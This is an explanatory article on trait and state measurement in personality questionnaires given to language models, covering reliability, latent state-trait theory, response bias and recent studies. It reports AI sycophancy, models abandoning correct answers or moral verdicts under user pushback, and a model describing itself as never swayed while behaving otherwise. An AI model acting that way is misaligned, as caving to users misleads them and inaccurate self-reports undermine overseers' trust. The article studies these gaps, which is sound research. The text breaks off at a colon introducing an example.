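# Trait and State Measures in Questionnaire Assessment of Language Models

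## Traits, states and questionnaires, in people and in language models

Psychologists describe personality largely through questionnaires. People rate statements about themselves, and the ratings are added up into scores for characteristics such as anxiety or sociability. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hoping to learn with little effort how a model tends to behave. These scores are self-reports because they come from the respondent's ratings of itself. A behavioural measure is a score based on what the respondent does in a task.

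A language model's self-reports can disagree with its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, how often it would abandon a correct answer if a user pushed back. They asked this separately for each subject in a large bank of exam questions, and the model answered 0% every time. Its measured rate differed from subject to subject, so it did abandon correct answers in at least some subjects.

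A figure of 0% allows no exceptions. A milder self-description, such as "I am rarely swayed by others", could be true in general and still fail on the one occasion when somebody tests it. Whether a dropped answer counts against such a description depends on whether the description is about what psychologists call a trait or a state.

### Trait and state

A trait is a tendency that stays roughly stable across occasions and situations. A state is what a respondent reports or does on one occasion, in one context. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two emails from a student called John, whose personality is the same in both but whose state differs. In one email, he has been stuck for hours, is starting to panic and apologises for writing at all. In the other, he has narrowed his work down to two directions and is keen to discuss both.

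The best-known instrument built on this distinction is the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which Charles Spielberger, Richard Gorsuch and Robert Lushene published in 1970. It has twenty statements for trait anxiety and twenty for state anxiety, and people rate each one on a four-point scale. The halves differ largely in their instructions. On the trait half, people report how they generally feel, from "almost never" to "almost always". On the state half, they report how they feel at this moment, from "not at all" to "very much so". Nervousness, for example, can be measured as a trait with "I generally feel nervous" or as a state with "right now I feel nervous". A patient waiting for surgery may well score high on the state half and about average on the trait half.

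Wording an item to ask about a trait doesn't guarantee that the answer will reflect only that trait. Someone who is anxious this morning may remember the whole year as more anxious than it was, and their trait score will then partly reflect how they felt that morning. A model's trait score can also reflect temporary conditions, because every answer comes from a particular prompt on a particular run.

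### From ratings to scores

Most personality studies of language models use the Big Five, which describes personality along five dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion, agreeableness (being warm and cooperative) and neuroticism (being prone to worry and low mood). The Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire for these traits, has eight to ten short statements for each. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly").

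Items can be forward-keyed, so that agreement indicates a high level of the trait, or reverse-keyed, so that agreement indicates a low level. For extraversion, "is talkative" is forward-keyed and "tends to be quiet" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the scorer flips each reverse-keyed rating by subtracting it from 6. Someone who gives "talkative" a 4 and "quiet" a 2 therefore gets two 4s and an extraversion score of 4. Someone who gives both statements a 4 gets a 4 and a 2, which average to 3, the scale's midpoint. Without the flip, a habit of agreeing (one form of response bias) would look like extraversion.

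To see whether two scores go together, researchers usually compute the Pearson correlation, r. If x and y are the two scores and x̄ and ȳ their averages over all respondents, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The correlation is +1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9%. If one of the scores never varies, the denominator is zero and the correlation is undefined. This happened with Llama's self-report, which was always 0%.

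Reliability is the share of score variation that is systematic and not random noise. One way to estimate it is to give the same test twice and correlate the results (test-retest reliability). Another is to check whether the items of a scale rise and fall together. The usual statistic for that is Cronbach's alpha, which for k items is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score).

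Alpha is near 0 when the items are uncorrelated and approaches 1 when they rise and fall together, because the total then varies much more than the items do separately.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users take it to measure. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts behaviour, and it is the part of validity that matters most to anyone who wants to know how a model will act. A reliable score can have no predictive validity. Shoe size, for example, can be measured very reliably but does not predict honesty.

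### The person–situation debate

Psychologists spent much of the 1970s and 1980s arguing over how well trait questionnaires predict behaviour, even in people. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed the existing research and found that they predicted it poorly. Correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour observed in other ways typically fell between 0.20 and 0.30, which leaves more than nine tenths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People who were honest in one setting were often less so in another, and Mischel concluded that psychologists had attributed to character much that was due to the situation.

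Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that one act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour, just as one exam question is a poor test of a pupil's ability. He had people record their feelings and behaviour daily for several weeks. One day's records predicted another's poorly, but averages over many days predicted each other well. Much of this effect is arithmetic, because averaging largely cancels out whatever is peculiar to a single day. If behaviour on any two days correlates at only 0.20, two separate fourteen-day averages correlate at about 0.78.

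However, this reply only defends predictions of a person's average behavior, and predictions of what they will do on a particular occasion remain about as weak as Mischel found them.

William Fleeson's 2001 paper resolved part of the dispute by proposing that a trait be treated as a distribution of states. On this view, an extravert is someone who is talkative more often than others. Participants described their own behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. Each person's behaviour covered most of the range on every dimension, and extraverts had plenty of quiet hours, but each person's average hardly changed from one stretch of days to the next. Summarising the research that followed, Harry and Feng (2026) report in *Personas Are Not People* that most of the variation in trait-related behaviour is within persons, from one moment to the next.

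Harry and colleagues report a similar split for written text. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, every post from a different community, and estimated a psychological profile for each post. About 74% of the variation lay within users and 26% between them. These figures describe people rather than models, and even for people they need some caution because the 74% includes measurement error, which may be large. GPT-4o filled in the scales from features of the text, and two ways of extracting those features gave scores for the same trait that correlated at only 0.06 on average. Harry and colleagues answer that noise would have made the 74% figure vary across the 26 dimensions, and it barely did. But the figure would also be stable if every dimension had a similar amount of noise.

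In the Llama example, one dropped answer would be weak evidence against "rarely swayed by others", just as one rude remark is weak evidence against a friendly disposition. A rate over many questions is an average in Epstein's sense, so it can count against the description.

### How a model fills in a questionnaire

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used a procedure typical of the field in *The Personality Illusion*. Each prompt contained one statement, the five-point scale and an instruction to reply with only a single number. They ran every item under three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation): an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". They also used three temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is) and repeated each combination three times, which gave 27 answers per item for each model.

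In a later study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same group (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) put the whole questionnaire into one prompt instead. This costs less to run and is closer to what a person sees on paper, but it also lets the answers affect each other. When a model rates item 20, its ratings for items 1 to 19 are part of the text it is continuing, so a pattern that started by chance can continue through later items. Agreement between items is then weaker evidence of a common tendency behind them. Presenting each item in a fresh conversation removes that influence.

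A tester can also score an item without sampling any answers. Before a language model produces a word or digit, it computes a probability for every possible continuation, and some systems let the tester read these probabilities. If the probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.20, the expected rating is 3.7. Repeated sampling at the standard temperature would approach the same average slowly, while sampling at temperature zero would return 4 every time and hide the spread. Many commercial models don't expose the probabilities, though, and a model that writes out its reasoning first has no single set of them, because they depend on what it has just written.

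Whichever method the tester picks, some items fit language models badly. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, point to statements such as "I leave my belongings around", which don't sensibly apply to software, and to several studies in which models frequently refused to answer. Instructing a model to reply with only a number suppresses the refusals but doesn't make the item apply.

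### Who is the respondent?

When a person fills in a questionnaire, it is clear who the respondent is, but with a language model there are at least three candidates. The respondent could be the weights, the billions of numbers that are set by training and stay the same across conversations. It could be the weights together with a particular system prompt, which is what users of a particular product interact with. Or it could be a character that the model plays in response to a persona prompt.

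A questionnaire's reliability statistics can depend on what varies between administrations. Kocielnik and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory to eleven models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, under two sets of conditions. In one, they varied only the temperature, the random seed and the wording of the system prompt. In the other, they had each model play thirty different characters. Average alpha for extraversion was 0.24 when only the technical settings varied and 0.86 when the characters varied, close to the 0.88 usual for American college students.

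Alpha can be high only if the cases differ from each other systematically, so a higher alpha with personas does not show that they make a model a more reliable respondent. Thirty characters will include shy ones and outgoing ones, so scores on the extraversion items rise and fall together from character to character. Repeated runs of one unaltered model may differ only by noise. GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same answers under every technical setting, and its alpha was about zero even though its answers were not erratic. The alpha of 0.86 with personas is good evidence that these models can play a range of characters coherently, but it does little to show that the weights have a stable level of extraversion.

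The same spread of scores can be variation between respondents or within one, depending on what counts as the respondent. If the persona is the respondent, thirty personas are thirty respondents, each with something like traits of its own, whereas if the weights are the respondent, the personas are thirty conditions under which one respondent answered. Most comparisons of "GPT" with "Claude" treat the weights as the respondent, though usually not explicitly. Harry and Feng, who study simulated populations, treat the persona as the respondent, but argue that a fixed description still leaves out how situations affect people. For example, someone who is careful and formal with colleagues may joke all evening with friends, and a fixed profile doesn't capture that change.

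### What counts as an occasion?

An occasion is one administration under one set of conditions. The obvious way to get a second occasion with a person is to wait, but waiting alone doesn't change a model. Its weights don't change with time, and unless the software adds a memory, nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. A test next month is equivalent to a test in ten seconds, provided the company hasn't put a new version behind the same name. A new occasion comes from a different prompt, a different conversation history, or another random sample.

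Test-retest results for models are hard to interpret for this reason. Zierahn and colleagues found studies in which repeated Big Five scores were similar and one in which the scores had limited stability over time. They note that the studies with similar scores did not report test-retest coefficients. Even if those studies had, readers would need to know what changed between the two tests to interpret the coefficients.

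Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. The test design in *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) starts with an answerable factual question, then adds pressure in the form of disagreement, a claim to authority, an emotional appeal, misleading evidence or plain insistence. Each kind of pressure is a different occasion, and a model that resists one may not resist the others.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how much a model's susceptibility to a user's stated opinions can differ from its susceptibility to a user's doubts. They replayed moral questions to eleven recent models along with each model's own earlier verdict, then added one line from the user. They compared the results with identical replays that lacked the line. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the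 comparison replay. When the user expressed hedged doubt about the verdict without offering another, the increase was under 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with increases of 13 points for the stated opinion and 22 for the doubt. Across ten of the models, the rankings by susceptibility to stated opinions and to doubts were essentially unrelated (an average rank correlation of −0.01). Rankings from different wordings of the same type of line agreed well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.88, so noise alone does not explain the discrepancy.

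"Rarely swayed by others" therefore combines at least two tendencies that these models show to quite different degrees, so there is no single behaviour for a questionnaire score to predict.

Zierahn and colleagues go further and doubt that "trait" is the right word for anything a model has. They say that a personality trait in people is internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and that it distinguishes individuals, influences their behaviour and summarises it usefully. They find that models fully meet none of these six criteria. The standard for consistency across situations seems too strict, since Mischel's evidence is that people don't fully meet it either, and a tendency can be real even if its expression varies with context. Their point about individual differences is harder to answer. Most studies find much the same profile in every model, high on openness, conscientiousness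 and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. If models differ this little, trait scores can do little to distinguish them.

### Correlations between models and within one model

A researcher who has self-report and behavioural scores from several runs of each of several models can compute two different correlations. A between-model correlation uses each model's average scores to measure whether models with higher questionnaire scores also show more of the behaviour. A within-model correlation uses repeated runs of a single model under varied conditions to measure whether the behaviour is also greater in runs with higher questionnaire scores.

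They may even differ in sign. In the invented figures below, each cell gives self-rated agreeableness on the five-point scale, followed by the share of correct answers that the model dropped under pressure.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 30% | 3.2, 25% | 3.4, 20% | 3.2, 25% |
| B | 3.5, 40% | 3.7, 35% | 3.9, 30% | 3.7, 35% |
| C | 4.0, 50% | 4.2, 45% | 4.4, 40% | 4.2, 45% |

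The correlation across the three models' averages is +1, so the more agreeable models drop more answers. Within each model the correlation is −1, so a model drops fewer answers in the runs where it is more agreeable. Pooling all nine runs gives a correlation of about +0.66, which matches neither the between-model nor the within-model correlation.

A company choosing among models needs the between-model correlation, which indicates whether a model with a higher score will behave differently from the others. Once it has chosen, the within-model correlation is more useful for learning under which conditions that model is likely to cave. Kocielnik and colleagues mainly report within-model correlations, but they add that differences between models in self-report did go along with differences in behaviour, so the questionnaires still have some use for choosing a model.

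The two figures also tend to be based on very different amounts of data. Kocielnik and colleagues had about 54 runs for each within-model correlation, enough for a correlation of 0.27 to be significant at the 5% level. With one average from each of eleven models, a correlation must reach about 0.60 to be significant. More runs per model make the averages more precise but don't increase the number of models.

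## Separating stable variation from variation between occasions

Repeated testing can show how much of a questionnaire score reflects the respondent's usual level and how much reflects the occasion, which a single score can't. Latent state-trait theory explains how to interpret the results. Rolf Steyer and other psychologists developed the theory for human data, starting from the observation that people always fill in a questionnaire in some situation. *A Theory of States and Traits—Revised* (Steyer, Mayer and colleagues, 2015) gave the theory new definitions in terms of probability.

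### Trait, occasion and error

The theory splits the score Y of one respondent on one occasion into three parts:

Y = T + O + E.

T is the trait, the respondent's general level. O is the occasion effect, or how far the situation moves the respondent from that level. E is measurement error, such as a misread item. T and O together make up the latent state, which Bader, Columbus and colleagues (2025) define in *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures* as the score to expect from a given person in a specific situation. For example, the anxiety of a patient in a waiting room is partly the patient's usual anxiety and partly the effect of the waiting room.

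O and E average zero and are uncorrelated with T. If they are also uncorrelated with each other, the variances add up, and dividing by the total turns them into shares:

consistency = Var(T) / Var(Y)

occasion specificity = Var(O) / Var(Y)

reliability = consistency + occasion specificity.

Nacke and Mayer (2025), in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, explain that in a good anxiety questionnaire, trait items should have high consistency and low specificity, and state items the reverse. Bader and colleagues accordingly treat high specificity as a merit in a state measure. A state scale may therefore be working properly even if its scores barely correlate from one week to the next.

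Separating O from E requires at least two measures on each occasion, such as two halves of an anxiety scale. A bad morning raises scores on both halves, while a misread item affects only one. If the halves measure the same thing equally well, their covariance (the correlation before dividing by the two standard deviations) on the same morning estimates Var(T) + Var(O). The covariance between one half today and the other half next week estimates Var(T) alone. The difference is Var(O), and the remaining variance is error. With a single score per occasion, this subtraction is impossible and situation effects are mixed with error, as Geiser, Bishop and colleagues (2013) point out in *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*.

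Many studies have only that single score and report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variation that lies between respondents:

ICC = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(O) + Var(E)].

Under the assumptions above, the ICC equals the consistency. The remainder, 1 − ICC, includes both occasion effects and error, so it equals occasion specificity only when there is no error.

### A worked example

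Suppose a behavioural measure has variance shares of 0.30 for trait, 0.50 for occasion and 0.20 for error. Its reliability is 0.80, which most researchers would find respectable.

Scores from two separate occasions have only T in common. Their covariance is therefore 0.30, and so is their correlation, because each score has a variance of 1. A measure can capture the state well and still predict scores on the next occasion poorly.

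Suppose that a questionnaire measures the trait perfectly. Its covariance with behaviour on one occasion is Var(T), or 0.30, and the two standard deviations are √0.30 and 1. The correlation is 0.30/√0.30 = √0.30, or about 0.55. Better wording or a longer scale cannot raise this limit, because the rest of the variance in behaviour comes from the occasion and from error. A more realistic questionnaire that correlates 0.80 with the trait would correlate about 0.44 with behaviour. A perfect measure of the state on that occasion could correlate √0.80, or about 0.89, with behaviour.

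Averaging over occasions raises the trait share. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the share for an average of k independent occasions, where ρ is the share for one:

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Averaging scores over ten occasions gives a trait share of 3.0/3.7, or about 0.81. The trait variance stays at 0.30, while the occasion variance falls from 0.50 to 0.05 and the error variance from 0.20 to 0.02. The total is then 0.37, and 0.30/0.37 is again about 0.81. Adding items on a single occasion raises the trait share much less, because it reduces only the error variance. Even with unlimited items, a single occasion would give a trait share of only 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38.

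Averaging over runs works this well only if the occasions are independent, and independence is easy to lose with language models. Suppose that 0.20 of the occasion variance comes from how each model reacts to a particular system prompt. If the tester uses that prompt in all ten runs, this part no longer averages out. The variance of the average is then 0.30 for the trait, 0.20 for the reaction to the prompt, 0.03 for the remaining occasion effects and 0.02 for error, so the trait share falls from 0.81 to about 0.55. Yet the scores would look more stable than before, because two such averages, both taken with the same prompt, would correlate at 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91.

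A researcher studying how one respondent's scores change between occasions needs a different ratio, Var(O) / [Var(O) + Var(E)], which Nacke and Mayer call within-subject reliability. In the example it is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71. This ratio limits how strong a within-model correlation can be, because when error causes most of the change in a model's scores, there is little real change for another measure to correlate with.

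### Which changes count as a state?

The tester decides what changes between a language model's measurement occasions, so the variance shares depend on the tester's choices as well as on the model. Consistency will be high if the tester varies only the random seed, and much lower if the tester also varies the persona.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats each source of variation as one way a test can misrepresent the wider range of tests that someone might have run. How to classify a source depends on the claim the score has to support. Noise is variation that doesn't repeat under the same conditions. A method effect is a repeatable shift caused by the form of the test rather than the characteristic being measured. A state effect is a repeatable shift in the characteristic itself.

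| What changes | Usual reading | When to read it differently |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from one prompt | Noise | State, if an early random choice sends a long conversation down a different path |
| Item order | Method effect | Noise, if every run uses a new random order |
| Wording of an item | Method effect | Different content, if the new wording changes the meaning |
| Instruction and option symbols | Method effect | State, if the instruction asks for a different attitude |
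| Persona | State, if the weights are the respondent | Trait, if the character is the respondent |
| Language | Method effect, if the translation shifts the meaning | State, if the model also behaves differently in that language |
| Conversation history | State, if the content changes how the model acts | Method effect, if the model only copies its earlier ratings |

Researchers can tell a state from a method effect by checking whether the shift also appears in a second measure with a different format. If an insulting conversation raises a model's neuroticism score and also makes its later replies more apologetic, it is reasonable to call the change a state. If switching the answer options from numbers to letters raises the score but no other measure changes, it is more reasonable to call the rise a method effect.

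*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) raises a related question about chatbots with a personality prompt, which express the same personality differently in different settings. This variation could be inconsistency, or it could resemble the way people adjust to their company. The second interpretation is compatible with Fleeson's view of a trait as a distribution of states, but only if the same setting produces the same shift again. Testing this requires more than one run per setting.

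### How far the prompt moves the answers

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of unstable scores, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, using a test framework they call PERSIST. They collected over 2 million responses from 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters, and added two Claude models in one experiment. The questionnaires were the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad, which covers manipulativeness, grandiosity and callousness. In the main experiment, each model answered the items one by one at temperature zero, in 250 random orders, with its earlier answers still in the conversation.

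For each item, Tosato and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the ratings across the 250 orders. Larger models varied less, but the researchers report standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale even for models with over 400 billion parameters. Only one model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B, took part in the reordering experiment at temperature zero. A standard deviation of 0.3 is also fairly modest, since a model that rates an item 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the tenth would have one that large.

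Item order affects answers in this experiment only because earlier answers stay in the conversation. Keeping this history made the 19 models under 50 billion parameters more variable, and the four larger models less variable, than asking each item in a new conversation. Smaller models may carry early drift into later answers, while larger ones may use their earlier answers to stay consistent, but the experiment doesn't establish either mechanism.

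Tosato and colleagues also found that rewording each item in 100 ways significantly increased variability in the four larger models, but not in the smaller ones. In an experiment at temperature 0.6 that included GPT-OSS, DeepSeek and Claude models, letting models reason in writing before answering generally increased variability too. They suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and then follows it to a different rating. Items rewritten to suit software, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue", were about as unstable as the originals, so badly fitting items can't fully explain the instability.

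They conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, which goes well beyond their self-report data. A standard deviation within models is also weak evidence about a trait until it is compared with the differences between models. If the standard deviation on an item is 0.3 within models and 0.8 between them, the ICC is 0.88, but if the between-model figure is only 0.1, the ICC falls to 0.10. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied more than people's when a questionnaire was repeated, and that models were highly sensitive to changes in item wording.

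Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, studied wanted and unwanted variation in one design. They crossed five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the item's wording and the option symbols (1–5, I–V, A–E and so on), which makes 3,125 prompts for each item. They used these prompts to give the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad to thirteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

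Schwager and colleagues read the probabilities of the five options instead of sampling answers. They measured the distance between two prompts by how much probability would have to move, and over how many scale steps, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. If one prompt puts all the probability on 3 and the other puts it all on 4, the distance is 1. On the Big Five Inventory, two prompts that described the same persona and meant the same thing were on average 0.50 to 1.05 steps apart, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols shifted the probabilities further than rewording the persona or the item.

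They then calculated what they call the artifact share:

artifact share = variation explained by the four wording components / (the same + variation explained by the persona).

For most models and most items, this share was above 50%. The persona's influence grew with model size, but the share stayed above 50% for some items even at 14 billion parameters. In models this small, the choice between "1–5" and "A–E" as answer labels can affect the answers as much as the persona does.

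The 50% line is somewhat arbitrary because the numerator combines four components, which are compared with only one, and the result depends on how much the five personas differ. One persona is a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography and yoga and puts off reviewing her finances, which gives little indication of whether she starts quarrels. A wider range of characters, such as the thirty that Kocielnik and colleagues used, would probably have raised the persona's share. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may contain too little information about the traits. They also suggest averaging each persona's answers over all versions of the prompt, but haven't tested this. It should cancel much of the method effect, just as averaging over occasions reduces the variation between them.

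### Profiles that come back

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) kept the procedure fixed and tested whether each model's profile would reappear. In April 2026 they gave 157 items from seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2. Each model answered all the items five times in Chinese and five times in English, with each item in a separate request.

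Classifiers trained on four of the five runs identified the model from its ratings alone in 81% to 83% of cases in the fifth run, where guessing would succeed in 11%. Classifiers trained on the English answers reached up to 78% accuracy on the Chinese ones, and those trained on the Chinese answers reached up to 73% on the English ones. Much of what distinguishes the models therefore persists across the two languages, which is stronger evidence of stable differences than repeating an identical prompt could give.

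The pattern of missing answers was part of the signature. After up to five attempts, 13% of the items still had no valid rating. The figure was 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of missing answers alone identified the model 67% to 78% of the time. This complicates comparisons of trait scores because Shao and colleagues average only the items a model answered, so two models' extraversion scores may be based on different questions.

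They also report high intraclass correlations for most models, but these need careful reading. For each model and language, they used a version called ICC(3,1), which for five runs is

ICC(3,1) = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + 4 × MS_error).

MS_items reflects how much the items' average ratings differ, and MS_error reflects how much the ratings vary from run to run after removing any shift common to all items. Items take the place of the respondents in the earlier formula. A high value means that a model accepts and rejects the same statements each time. Any model that reliably accepts the flattering statements and rejects the cruel ones will get a high value, even if every other model does the same. The evidence that profiles are specific to a model comes instead from the classifiers and from the finding that two runs of one model resembled each other more than runs of different models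 did.

ICCs from different studies may also not be comparable because a shift that raises every rating equally can affect them differently. Such a shift does not affect ICC(3,1), but it lowers the coefficient in *PTCBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how locations and events change models' personality scores, because that coefficient includes a separate term for variation between occasions.

Shao and colleagues' results are compatible with those in PERSIST, where Tosato and colleagues changed the conditions on purpose. Shao and colleagues' items couldn't influence one another, and only the random sampling changed between runs of the main procedure. When they tried a second prompt with the same meaning in June, the GPT-5.4 models' ratings moved little and some other models' moved more. The companies may have updated their models in the meantime, so the new wording may not explain all of the change.

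Any estimate of the trait variance from nine models is also rough. If the models' true levels are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between them runs from less than half the estimate to more than 3.5 times the estimate. Shao and colleagues describe the profiles as response tendencies and decline to call them personalities.

### People's states and simulated people

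The full title of Harry and colleagues' study of Reddit posts includes the claims that "State Beats Trait" and that language models are "State-Blind". "State Beats Trait" refers to people's writing, which varied more within users than between them. Neither phrase is about the states of language models. Harry and colleagues computed an ICC and called the remaining variance occasion specificity. In the worked example above, the same method would put the occasion share at 70%, when the true share is 50%.

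As a check, they subtracted each Reddit community's average score from the posts in it and recomputed the ICC. If each community shifted everyone's scores in the same direction, this should have removed variation within users and raised the ICC. Instead, the ICC fell slightly, from 0.273 to 0.266. Most of the variation within users therefore seems to come from differences between individual posts, from people reacting differently to the same community, or from error.

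Harry and colleagues claim that models ignore the state of the user. They put value-laden questions to three models on behalf of users with six different psychological profiles and got nearly the same response for each profile. Reward models, which score responses during training, did react to the profile, but some scored an identical response higher for a vulnerable user and others scored it lower. These results concern how models treat people and do not estimate how much a model's own scores vary between occasions.

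Harry and Feng apply the same decomposition to simulated people, meaning models that act out written profiles. They give the example of a city testing a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. If the profile includes "distrusts authorities", the test would suggest that no warning will work, and without that phrase it would suggest that any warning will.

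They divide a person's response to a situation into a part that everyone shares and a part specific to that person. A model given a fixed profile and a situation has no information about how the person changes from one situation to another, so it can only guess, and its guess would apply equally to anyone with the same profile. From this and two further assumptions, they prove that a fixed profile, however detailed, cannot reproduce the person-specific part.

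A fixed profile could give the model the missing information if it were allowed to say, for example, that a resident ignores official messages and trusts the neighbours. Harry and Feng's preferred design stores something similar, a set of identities such as parent or employee, and selects one to suit the situation. In their test on the Reddit data, fixed profiles made each simulated person act almost identically everywhere, far more so than real people do. The new design came closer to real people on all five personality traits. But the person-specific signal was near zero for every system, so the test couldn't settle the point the proof is about. Still, high consistency in a persona-prompted model may mean that the simulation leaves out most of the effect of situations on people.

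### Why a stable answer is not yet a trait

Some questionnaires written for language models give very stable scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs and Cronbach's alphas from 0.930 to 0.974.

 

The 25 models answered in independent conversations, so they weren't copying earlier ratings. The paper's title indicates that these steady self-descriptions still didn't match what the models did. The scales reliably measure how each model describes itself, which is narrower than how it tends to act.

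Stable differences between people can also be specific to single questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyzes data from 2,058 people who answered the same 49 survey items twice. With each item's average removed, the two sets of answers correlated at 0.612, so about 61% of the variation was stable. This stable share combined 6.4% from people's general tendency to answer higher or lower across all the items with 54.8% specific to the combination of person and item. People gave much the same answer when a question was repeated, but their answer to one question did little to predict their answers to the others. The items came from several instruments, so some of the 54.8% may reflect narrower traits that a few items share.

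A model's signature could be of the same kind. A classifier can recognise a model from its odd but repeatable answers to a dozen unrelated items, and those answers needn't reflect a level of extraversion or any other trait. To be evidence of a trait, answers to the items of a scale have to agree with each other, and the differences between models have to persist across new wordings, orders and languages.

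Even then, a consistent error could remain. For example, a model that picks 4 whatever the item says will give the same answers in every order, wording and language.

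## How response bias can look like a trait

If a model rates every statement a 4, its answers are clearly not evidence of a personality. Most biased respondents are harder to spot because their answers also depend partly on the items' content. Separating trait from bias requires both forward- and reverse-keyed items and a rule for how the two combine in an answer.

### Trait and bias in one answer

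Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a respondent's rating of an item as

x = m + k(T − m) + B + E.

The midpoint m is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and T is the respondent's trait level on that scale. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. B is the response bias, which is positive for a respondent who leans towards the top of the scale and negative for one who leans towards the bottom. E is noise.

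The keying multiplies the trait but not the bias. A worrier rates "I worry about things" high and "I keep my cool" low, while someone with a positive bias rates both higher than their trait level warrants. Over many items the noise largely cancels, so the average raw ratings, before any flipping, are

forward mean: F = T + B

reverse mean: R = 2m − T + B.

Subtracting one mean from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

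T = m + (F − R)/2

B = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model's raw ratings average 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, which is close to the midpoint, and its estimated bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0, which reflects a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. The forward items alone would have given a score of 4.2, making the model look clearly extraverted, while the reverse items alone would have given 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, making it look clearly introverted.

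If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score after flipping comes to

T + (1 − 2p)B.

With balanced keying, where p is one half, the bias drops out of the score. With no reverse-keyed items, all of it stays in.

### What the sign of a correlation reveals

The two means also show whether trait or bias accounts for more of the differences within a group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward mean have a low reverse mean, and the correlation between the means is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together and the correlation is positive. As long as trait and bias are uncorrelated,

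Cov(F, R) = Cov(T + B, −T + B) = Var(B) − Var(T).

The constant 2m has no effect on the covariance. Ignoring noise, each mean has a variance of Var(T) + Var(B), so the correlation is

r = [Var(B) − Var(T)] / [Var(B) + Var(T)].

Rearranging this gives (1 + r)/2 as the share of the variance that comes from bias. A correlation of −1 means all the variance comes from the trait, 0 means the trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means all of it comes from bias.

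Meyer and colleagues applied this to the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five questionnaire with 300 items. They used archived answers from 20,993 people and new answers from 56 models. Of these models, 46 were open and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, and were tested in April 2026. They gave each model each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero.

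In people, the correlation between the two means ranged from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. In models, it ranged from +0.61 for agreeableness to +0.81 for extraversion. Bias therefore accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation between people and 81% to 90% of the variation between models.

The correlations stay between +0.55 and +0.74 without the five models that gave the same number to all 300 items. Leaving out the negated reverse-keyed items also barely changed the results, so trouble with negation isn't the explanation, even though language models often misread negated sentences and reverse-keyed items often contain a "not".

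The 81% to 90% range applies to raw answers but not to total scores on this questionnaire, because its keying is nearly balanced. The neuroticism scale has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed items, so only a tenth of B remains in the score. Bias accounts for 84% of the variation in the raw neuroticism means but, by the score formula, only about 5% of the variation in the total. If the scale had no reverse-keyed items, bias would account for 84% of the variation in the total as well. A balanced scale therefore removes most of this bias, although the remaining trait differences between models are small.

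### What the equation counts as bias

The equation treats anything that shifts both kinds of item in the same direction as bias. These invented respondents each rate one forward and one reverse item for neuroticism:

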